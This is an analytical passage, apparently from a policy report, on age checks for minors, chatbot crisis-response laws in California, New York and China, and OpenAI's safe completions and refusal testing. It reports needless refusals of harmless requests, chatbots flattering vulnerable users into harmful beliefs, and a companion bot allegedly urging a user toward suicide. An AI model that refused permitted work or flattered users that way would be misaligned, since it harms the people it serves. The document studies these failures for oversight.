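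Koh (2026) goes further, arguing in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that checks should be compulsory. In the example above, that would mean checking all 900,000 adults, instead of the 45,000 whom the predictor inconveniences. That is 855,000 extra checks, or about 86 for each minor the predictor missed. Compulsory checks are easier to justify for a service that offers erotic chats than for one that helps with spreadsheets.

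An adult wrongly flagged as under 18 loses access to lawful material until they verify their age. A novelist may lose help with a violent scene, and ChatGPT may discuss eating disorders with an adult who has one as it would with a child. The restrictions may last a few minutes for someone with a passport and a phone, but they can last indefinitely for someone who has no accepted ID and whose age the selfie check misjudges, or for someone who doesn't want a record linking their identity to an account full of private questions.

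### What teenagers lose

Restrictions on sensitive subjects can also keep teenagers from information they need. A 15-year-old with a question about contraception, for example, may have nobody else they are willing to ask. According to a Common Sense Media survey, more than half of the children who use AI have asked it about their health or body, and over a third have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

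In the institute's tests, the current mode still gave advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty, and the advice was generally suitable for the user's age. But the testers found no difference between the answers for 13-year-olds and those for 17-year-olds, so the limits have to be either too strict for the older group or too loose for the younger. Separate age bands could help teenagers who give their real age, but an age predictor that struggles to tell 17 from 19 would do no better at telling 14 from 16.

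### False confidence

A parent who believes that ChatGPT recognises children may supervise less. The replies that mentioned the tester's age could strengthen that belief even though the account still had the adult settings. Linked accounts can also mislead parents. The institute explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. OpenAI responded that alerts take about three hours to activate after linking, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Teenagers could also get around the hours their parents had blocked by changing the time zone on their device.

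The mode is still useful despite these failures, because a refusal of sexual role play protects a child whether or not the alerts work. But the failures make it dangerous to advertise the mode as a substitute for supervision. OpenAI could reduce the risk with little effort by showing clearly on screen when the mode is on. Families can currently check the account's age category in the settings, but that won't reveal a second account that the teenager registered as an adult.

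### Barring minors altogether

In November 2025, Character.AI, a US service on which people talk with invented characters, excluded users under 18 from open-ended chats but kept some creative features for them, such as making stories and videos. For the chats, this is suppression. The case for suppression is stronger there than on ChatGPT, because the service's main product, endless conversation with an affectionate character, is also the hazard, and little of it would be left in a safer form. ChatGPT can stop engaging in romantic conversation with teenagers and still help them with subjects such as photosynthesis. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* makes roughly this argument.

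A service that bars minors, as Character.AI does, still has to identify them. Like ChatGPT, Character.AI relies on an age model backed by outside checks, and any minor the model misses gets the adult version on either service.

A ban also gives teenagers more reason to lie. Suppose that 70 per cent of 100,000 minors state their real age if doing so gets them a restricted version, but only 30 per cent do if it gets them excluded. If the predictor catches half of those who lie, 15,000 minors reach the adult version under the restriction and 35,000 under the ban. The ban keeps more minors out of the adult version only if more than 40,000 of the 70,000 potential liars give up on the service. No survey has measured these shares, but blocks clearly move some use elsewhere. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 44 per cent of teenage AI users had had a tool blocked or banned, and that 59 per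 cent of those then switched to a personal device. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten children in the United Kingdom already use AI chatbots, a larger share than among adults, so a general ban would require many children to give up a long-established habit.

When OpenAI launched a separate mode for minors, Torney and Radesky supported the idea in principle. After the tests, their institute called on OpenAI to block teenagers from ChatGPT until independent testing shows that the protections work, and to treat anyone who hasn't verified their age as a minor. The first demand depends on the second, because the accounts registered as 19-year-olds would otherwise have kept the adult version. But together they would require an age check from every adult who wants to use ChatGPT. A narrower step would be to keep the teen version open, start every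 unverified account in it, and require a check only from adults who want the material it restricts. OpenAI's rule about incomplete information already implies something close to this.

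## Crisis responses that laws require of companion chatbots

Laws in California, New York and China now require companion chatbots to have a fallback that depends on the user's state of mind, whatever their age. If a user says they are thinking of suicide, the chatbot has to direct them towards help.

California's law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI are openly marketed for this purpose. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also counts general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because many of them use emotional language and remember earlier chats. It cites a Minnesota report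 that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11 per cent do so daily.

### Why a refusal can be a poor response

A bare refusal works tolerably well when someone asks for something dangerous and can easily move on. But a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else, and "I can't help with that" leaves them alone with the problem. They may also decide that speaking up was a mistake and not tell anyone again.

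Carrying on as usual can be worse. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the committee cites researchers at Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London who describe a feedback loop. The chatbot's agreement strengthens a vulnerable user's harmful beliefs, and the user's next messages then draw out more agreement. Much like an insulin pump that has lost its sensor, the chatbot can't safely continue as normal or simply stop.

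Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's death. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. The committee's list of cases also includes a user who reported that his companion on the Nomi app had told him to kill himself. A company representative replied that Nomi did not want to "censor" the chatbot.

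### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

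The law excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can't discuss mental health or stray from the game, and simple smart speakers. It imposes duties on operators of a "companion chatbot platform", which the committee takes to mean a platform with several chatbots. That reading could exempt a company that offers only one, but the text sets no minimum number, so a court might disagree.

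If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, they may not protect a 14-year-old whom the operator has mistaken for an adult. That user would still be covered by the crisis referral requirement, which applies to every user.

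From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and their protocols for handling suicidal users. The reports contain no personal information, and the office publishes the data. An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits. Legislators replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

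Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. But the law requires maintaining a protocol, and it doesn't specify whether one missed crisis counts as a violation if the protocol normally works.

California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law restores outside scrutiny through independent child-safety audits, and adds annual risk assessments and a notice to parents when a child disables safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Operators must also alert parents to some crises, but news reports differ on which ones. The Los Angeles Times refers to certain cases in which a child has threatened self-harm, while CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from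 social media* refers to signs of emotional distress. The second trigger would be far broader, because it could include distress unrelated to self-harm, such as worry about an exam.

The year before, the governor had vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations.

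### New York's law on AI companions

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to the lawyer Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it covers systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. An industry group that opposed a later Californian bill considered California's definition too broad and wanted the state to adopt New York's.

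The main provision of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, reproduced by Public.Law, bans AI companions that lack a protocol to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. New York thus explicitly requires the detection that SB 243 mostly implies.

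Users must also see a notice that they are talking to an AI at the start of each session and every three hours, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. California also requires special notices for minors and reports to regulators, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. A separate New York bill proposed to ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. New York's attorney general enforces the existing law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The daily penalty gives operators a reason to fix a missing protocol quickly, but regulators may not notice a single failed conversation.

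### China's rules and the missing human takeover

Five Chinese agencies issued rules on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

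Article 13 requires two levels of response. If a provider finds that a user is having extreme mood swings, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows that their life is in danger, such as by carrying out suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene with suitable assistance and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The second level also applies to users who face or have suffered a serious financial loss, including victims of fraud.

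The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft measures, opened to comment in *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. Providers also had to cover such takeovers in their safety assessments. The final text drops both requirements. It still requires providers to employ content-management staff suited to the size of the service, but those staff do not have to speak to the user.

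Article 12 of the final text also requires providers to ask all users for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, whereas the draft required these contact details only from minors and older people. The person who responds to a crisis is therefore more likely to be a relative or friend than a trained employee.

The rules for minors are the strictest of the three. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Providers must identify minors by effective means, switch them to a minors' mode or take other prescribed measures, and offer a way to complain about mistakes. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts.

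A provider must send the Chinese authorities a safety assessment when a service launches and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the service identifies and handles extreme states. Fines can reach 100,000 yuan if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. New York's maximum penalty would reach that higher amount in about two days, but the Chinese authorities can also order a service to stop.

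### The three laws as specifications

The table reads the crisis duties against the six items that a complete fallback specification needs.

| Item | California, SB 243 | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same, with "reasonable efforts" to detect it | Extreme mood swings; a clear threat to life or health |
| Required behaviour | Refer to a crisis service; prevent suicide and self-harm content | Refer to a crisis service | Calm and encourage; then assist and contact someone |
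| Time limit | None | Referral on detection | "Promptly" |
| Exit condition | None | None | None |
| Notice | Referral shown to the user; protocol published | Referral shown to the user | Contact informed in severe cases |
| Record | Annual count of referrals | None in the section on crises | Logs and safety assessments |

None of the laws sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum rate of false alarms. A system that recognises only the word "suicide" would miss someone who writes that their family would be better off without them. Whether such a system complies with New York's law would presumably depend on whether it made reasonable efforts. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but names none. Clinicians have tested questionnaires for this purpose, but one that works when a nurse asks the questions may not work on the slang in a teenager's messages.

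California's annual count of crisis referrals can't show how accurately a chatbot detects crises. If one operator reports 10,000 referrals and another 1,000, the first may have more users, more users in crisis, or a detector that flags too many messages, or the second may have missed nine crises in ten. Operators don't have to report how many users they have, and the counts leave out the crises their detectors missed.

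The laws are also vague about what counts as an adequate response. In New York and California, a chatbot can satisfy the explicit referral duty by displaying a phone number. California's separate duty to prevent suicide content should stop the chatbot from undermining the referral in its next reply, but it might still resume a romantic role play. Neither state requires the chatbot to detect whether the user called anyone or to behave differently afterwards. China requires more, but "necessary measures" could mean either a comforting message or a call from a counsellor.

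### A Californian proposal to pause the chat

Another California bill, AB 1988, would fill several of these gaps. It defines the trigger as a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The system would have to identify such statements from context rather than from keywords alone.

After the first such statement, the chatbot must warn the user, acknowledge their distress without judgement and show links to 988. A second statement within 72 hours starts a "crisis interruption pause", during which the chatbot stops replying and the user sees a message about human support until an employee or agent of the operator has reviewed the statements in context. The reviewer decides what to do under the operator's published policy and records why. Options include restarting the chat, closing the account and notifying contacts or the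 authorities.

The bill had passed the Assembly and reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). *Companion Chatbots* (2026), an analysis for the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, recommended supporting the bill.

Unlike the three laws, the bill specifies an exit condition, but it sets no deadline for the reviewer. A pause of two minutes and one of two days would both comply, and a pause that starts at 3 a.m. may last until the office opens. Waymo's cars had the same flaw in the San Francisco blackout, when they waited for a human answer with no effective time limit.

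### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It was testing this by late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch models mid-chat when the subject becomes sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing happens message by message, the switch is temporary, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

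Anthropic's fallback sends a dangerous request to a less capable model, while OpenAI's sends a distressed user to one it considers more careful. OpenAI's notice is weaker because users must ask whether they've been switched, and a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. Choosing a model separately for each message is also a problem. Someone may write about wanting to die, then ask for a recipe, and the default model could answer the second message although the danger hasn't passed.

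OpenAI also updated the default model on 3 October (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model recognises distress, calms a conversation and guides people towards professional care. OpenAI claims that the update reduced responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

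The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules before and after:

| Subject | Before | After | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. None of its values lies between 65 and 80 per cent, so OpenAI's headline figure must come from a different measurement. Responses about suicide improved least and ended with the lowest score, and about one in eleven still broke the rules.

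Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. This is a smaller gain than most in the table, though the comparison may involve different models and prompts. The experts' review is more persuasive evidence because people with clinical training can spot a reply that follows every rule but would still upset a patient. However, OpenAI chose the standard and published the results itself.

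The Decoder also reports that the updated model is more than 95 per cent reliable in longer and harder conversations. At 95 per cent, one conversation in twenty goes wrong if the figure applies to whole conversations. If it applies to each reply and errors are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has only a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent chance of having no errors. A test report should therefore state whether it scored replies or conversations.

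Risk can also build up over many messages, none of which is alarming by itself. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise such patterns, at first for self-harm and harm to others. Users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday chats with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries don't worsen ordinary conversations, but a preference test doesn't measure how many crises they help detect.

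### Independent tests

A study by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March 2026, measured the agreeableness that makes it dangerous for a chatbot to carry on as usual in a crisis. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49 per cent more often, on average, than crowdsourced human answers did. A single interaction with an agreeable AI about a conflict with another person made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right. Users also came to trust such systems more.

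The study didn't test suicidal users, but it suggests that users' approval is a poor measure of a crisis response, because people like agreeable answers that can harm them. This weakens OpenAI's preference test as evidence of safety.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT's teen protections came closer to a real crisis. One of the failures the institute found was missing alerts to parents, which OpenAI's compliance scores would not reveal because they cover only what the model writes. The sample was small and the testers were acting, so the results don't give a failure rate for real families.

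### End the chat, continue it or bring in a human

AB 1988's supporters want to pause the chat because they think it contributes to the crisis. They argue that a pause interrupts rumination and that the user then turns to a trained person. This is plausible for someone whose companion chatbot has spent weeks agreeing that life is hopeless, but the committee's explanation of the bill cites no trial of such pauses.

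A pause could also take away support that users value. The committee's own material quotes research in which users valued companions for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement, especially in times of stress, loss or limited access to other support. They felt the emotional effect even though they knew the companion was artificial. An abrupt pause could feel like abandonment to these users, and the bill's first warning gives them a reason to hide their next suicidal thought to avoid it. The bill forbids operators to describe the pause as a punishment, which may make it less upsetting, but the user still loses the companion's support. Character.AI removed teenagers' open-ended chats in stages, with an interim limit of two hours a day, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), but a crisis pause can't be gradual.

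Closing an account may not even keep the user off the service. OpenAI banned a user after its systems flagged her posts about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account.

The draft Chinese rule is attractive because a human who takes over can ask follow-up questions, judge the danger and call for help, but it would be hard to staff. According to the committee, OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. If a human took over for 20 minutes in each case, the work would take about 187,000 hours a week, or more than 5,300 people working 35 hours each. The Chinese draft's trigger was narrower, an explicit statement about suicide or self-harm, but the staff would also need training and would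 have to cover several languages and night shifts. An untrained moderator could do a suicidal person more harm than a well-tested automated reply.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on which of the three responses follows. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 weekly users express a real suicidal crisis, and that the detector flags 90 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 people in crisis and 4,995 who are not, so about 85 per cent of its alarms are false. If the service responds with a kind sentence and a phone number, those 4,995 people lose a few seconds. If it pauses their access, they cannot use the service until somebody reviews their case. If it calls a parent, some of them will face a frightening conversation because they quoted a song lyric or wrote a short story.

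AB 1988 reduces false triggers by waiting for a second statement, but only when the detector's errors are random. A novelist writing about a suicidal character will set off the detector again the next day for the same reason. Waiting also causes more missed triggers. If the detector catches each real statement 90 per cent of the time, a person who makes two reaches the pause only 81 per cent of the time.

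Bringing in a human also reduces users' privacy, because a moderator has to read some of their most private messages. A call to a guardian can reveal a teenager's sexuality or pregnancy along with the suicidal thoughts, and in some families the guardian is the reason for those thoughts. China's Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy while they identify risks, but makes no exception for a dangerous guardian. Users may stop writing about suicidal thoughts if they know their messages may reach their family.

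The best default is therefore for the chatbot to keep talking under restrictions. It should drop the role play, ask directly whether the person is safe, refer them to a crisis line and stay available while they decide. False alarms then do little harm, so the detector can be sensitive. A human should join when a user describes an immediate plan, preferably someone from a crisis service and with the user's agreement if there is time to ask. A pause makes more sense if the chatbot has begun to encourage self-harm, because its replies are then the hazard. Even then, the user should be able to reach a person at once, without waiting for a moderator to finish reading the conversation.

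## GPT-5's safe completions and the testing of context-dependent refusals

Since GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to respond to many risky requests with what it calls a safe completion. This is a limited answer that gives as much help as the safety policy allows, in place of a full answer or a flat refusal.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain what was wrong with the older method, refusal training, which taught a model to judge the request and then either answer fully or refuse. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, for the details of a circuit that ignites fireworks from a distance. It answered in full when they worded the question as an engineering problem, but replied only that it couldn't help when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

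OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that the person asking could be preparing a 4 July display, doing a school project or building a bomb. GPT-5 withheld the specifications and explained why. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

### How the training works

Training has two stages. In the first, developers give a model a request and the relevant safety policy, then record its reasoning and answer. They discard unsafe answers and train the new model on the rest, without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. From these examples, the new model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

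In the second stage, the model writes answers, two other models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The other, *h*, measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is

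*r* = *h* × *s*.

The table applies this to the fireworks question with invented scores.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Reasons, standards and a supplier checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a few of the restricted figures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which lets extra helpfulness make up for a mild violation even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy. An answer gains nothing from being more helpful only when *s* = 0. The safety score therefore has to fall steeply as soon as an answer violates the policy.

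OpenAI also changed its policy on crime, which had required the model to refuse any request that resembled a search for "advice or instructions". The decision now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how thieves steal cars, for example, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters, but only when it is clear. The model should refuse a user who clearly states an intention to do harm, even if it would give the same information to someone else.

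*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious variant, in which the model still refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This avoids the risk of a partial answer that reveals too much, but it also gives up the main benefit for the car-theft question, where a general answer does little harm.

### What the comparisons found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. They built the first, a controlled pair, to differ only in safety training, so any difference in results should come from that training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These two also differ in design, data and general ability.

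The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, and had each model answer every request four times. Another AI model graded the answers as safe or unsafe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

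In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point out of four. Part of that gain follows from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2. The gain doesn't mean the model gave malicious users much more of what they wanted.

People also judged answers to 2,000 of the requests about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer and hadn't seen OpenAI's policy.

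| Pair | Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers' findings are the best evidence in the paper because they don't depend on a grader that shares OpenAI's definition of safety. The reviewers still found one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

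GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its overall rate of moderate and high-risk answers was at least 65 per cent lower than o3's. Some of that difference may come from a better model rather than from safe completions. In the controlled comparison, safe completions left the safety score on these requests unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

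### What later system cards show

Safe completions remained in use after GPT-5. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described the safety measures as largely the same. On difficult cases from real traffic, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that compliance on hateful content rose from 80.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 98.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the July 2026 flagship, but compliance on graphic violence fell from 80.0 to 70.8 per cent.

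OpenAI chose these cases because its existing models handled them badly, so the failure rate on them is higher than in everyday use. To estimate the everyday rate, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply. It forecast that 0.07 per cent of replies would break the rules on sexual content, up from 0.05 per cent, and that 0.02 per cent would break the rules on mental health, down from 0.03 per cent. The method can't show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had also written the earlier replies.

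OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the "safe completion rate" its main safety measure. The name is misleading, because the rate counts every answer or action that the policy doesn't forbid, so a bare refusal would count. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately, and claims that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 on both measures.

### A policy for one question

A safe completion depends mainly on what the answer contains. But the same answer can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, so a provider also needs a context-dependent policy: a rule that maps a request and its context to an action. If *q* is the request and *c* what the system knows about the user and the setting, the policy picks

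*a* = *π*(*q*, *c*),

where *a* is an answer, a safe completion, a refusal, a switch to a weaker model or a handover to a human.

The question "How much paracetamol can I safely take in a day?" shows why context matters. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller sold without a prescription, but an overdose can destroy the liver. The table is a proposal, not any company's published policy.

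| Who asks | Action | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous adult | Answer | The maximum on the packet, the gap between doses, and a warning that cold remedies may contain the same drug |
| Presumed minor | Safe completion | The packet's directions for their age, and advice to check with a parent or pharmacist |
| User who has voiced suicidal intent | Human handover | No dose figures; a direct question about whether they have taken anything; a connection to a crisis service, or to emergency services if they have |
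| Verified clinician | Answer | The same limits, with adjustments for weight, liver disease and other medicines |

No row uses a refusal, because a teenager who is alone with a headache will take something anyway and is safer with the right directions. No row uses a weaker model either, because a weaker model can give the figure on the packet just as accurately.

The handover in the third row is stronger than the crisis referral that most laws require, because a question about doses may be part of a plan to overdose. Until a person answers, the chatbot should keep talking within the limits in the table. Asking the user what they have taken matters more than withholding the figure, which does little by itself because they can read the packet.

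### When contexts conflict

A rule that the strictest action always wins would be simple, but it would eventually lead to a refusal for someone in danger. These rules, applied in order, work better:

1. A possible overdose or suicidal intent determines the action, whoever is asking. A verified doctor who has voiced suicidal intent gets the handover, because a medical licence doesn't protect anyone from suicide and may make drugs easier to obtain.
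2. Verified evidence outweighs an estimate. If the age predictor classes a verified clinician as a minor, the clinician still gets the clinical answer.
3. An estimate that the user is a minor outweighs an unverified claim. A presumed minor who types "I'm a nurse" gets the minor's version.
4. If doubt remains, the system takes the action that does less harm if it is wrong. An adult who gets the minor's version only has to look at the packet.

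The policy also has to specify how long each context affects the chatbot's replies. A suicidal statement has to affect more than the next reply, which OpenAI's message-by-message routing doesn't ensure. But if the resulting restrictions last forever, someone who recovered years ago still can't get ordinary advice about a headache. A reasonable compromise would keep them for the whole conversation and for a fixed period in later ones, after which the chatbot would ask how the user is before lifting them.

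Providers already vary their models' behaviour by user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems flag as potentially high-risk. If those users don't learn of the change, it is close to the hidden weakening that Anthropic abandoned.

### Paired tests

A tester can check such a policy by sending two versions of a request that differ in one fact. The action should change as the policy specifies if the fact is relevant, and stay the same if it is not.

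| Version A | Version B | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Adult account | Account with a predicted age under 18 | Answer becomes safe completion |
| "I have toothache" | "I don't want to live any more" | Answer becomes human handover |
| User types "I'm a nurse" | Provider has verified a nurse's licence | General answer becomes clinical answer |
| Correct spelling | Several typing errors | None |
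| English | Spanish | None |
| User called Emma | User called Mohammed | None |

Both kinds of pair are necessary. A model that refuses everything passes every irrelevant pair, because its action never changes, but fails every relevant one. A relevant pair should count as a pass only if both answers are right.

Language models vary their answers at random, which complicates tests on pairs of requests that differ only in irrelevant details. If a model refuses a given request 20 per cent of the time, two runs of the same text will lead to different actions in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of cases. A tester who finds that typing errors change the action in 35 per cent of pairs therefore has little evidence that the errors have any effect. The tester should run each version several times and compare the refusal rates.

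*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) extends the irrelevant pair to groups of paraphrases with the same intent. Older benchmarks measured how often a model refused harmless requests, but they scored each request separately, so they couldn't show whether a small rewording would change the result.

Testers have to decide beforehand which facts are relevant. The two fireworks questions asked for the same information, but one sounded more suspicious. The difference in wording could justify a different action under refusal training, but it shouldn't under safe completions unless the wording amounts to a clear statement of harmful intent.

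### Tests over several messages

Testing whether a model uses a relevant fact from earlier in a conversation takes more than one message. In the painkiller case, a tester could put the suicidal statement ten messages before the question, or have the user take it back ("I was only joking") just before asking. In another useful test, an anonymous user claims to be a doctor only after the chatbot has withheld information.

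*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes multi-turn scenarios for finding needless refusals caused by a model's failure to consider the earlier conversation. OpenAI tests for the opposite error with simulated users who react to each reply and try to draw out a harmful one. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of ChatGPT, reports that 90.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied in the self-harm conversations, down from 96.7 per cent for the model it replaced.

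OpenAI released the update anyway. In an experiment with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the simulated conversations gave a different result. Both results can be right, because the simulated conversations are deliberately rare and hard, and a failure that appears only in them could easily go unnoticed among ordinary chats. But the fallback is meant to protect the people in those rare conversations, so the experiment is weak reassurance.

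### Unsafe help and needless refusal

Testers need separate scores for unsafe help and needless refusal because, as with age prediction, one error rate means little without the other. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, uses one AI judge to look for actions that broke a rule or caused harm and another to distinguish justified refusals from excessive ones.

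XSTest (2023), which set the pattern for tests of context-dependent refusals, combines 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous with 200 similar ones that are dangerous. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used it to measure the effect of adding a safety instruction to a recent open model, Qwen3.5-27B. The table compares the result with those of two biology tests of OpenAI's models, one run by OpenAI and one by the outside evaluator SecureBio.

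| Test | System | Dangerous requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| XSTest | The same, with the safety instruction | 78.5% | 24.0% |
| OpenAI, severe biology risks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, severe biology risks | GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 82.9% | 4.7% |

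In all three comparisons, the safer system also refused more harmless requests. For biology, this contradicts OpenAI's general claim that Astra is both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The trade-off may still be worthwhile where the harm is a possible epidemic. Astra also refuses far fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which refused 8.3 per cent in OpenAI's test.

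The XSTest result is harder to defend. Perhaps 100 of every 1,000 requests that sound dangerous really are. At that rate, the safety instruction would stop about 20 more dangerous requests and refuse about 97 more harmless ones. Training led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than the instruction did. *PsychoSafe*'s fine-tuned version of the model refused only 3.6 to 9.2 per cent of them, depending on the instructions it received.

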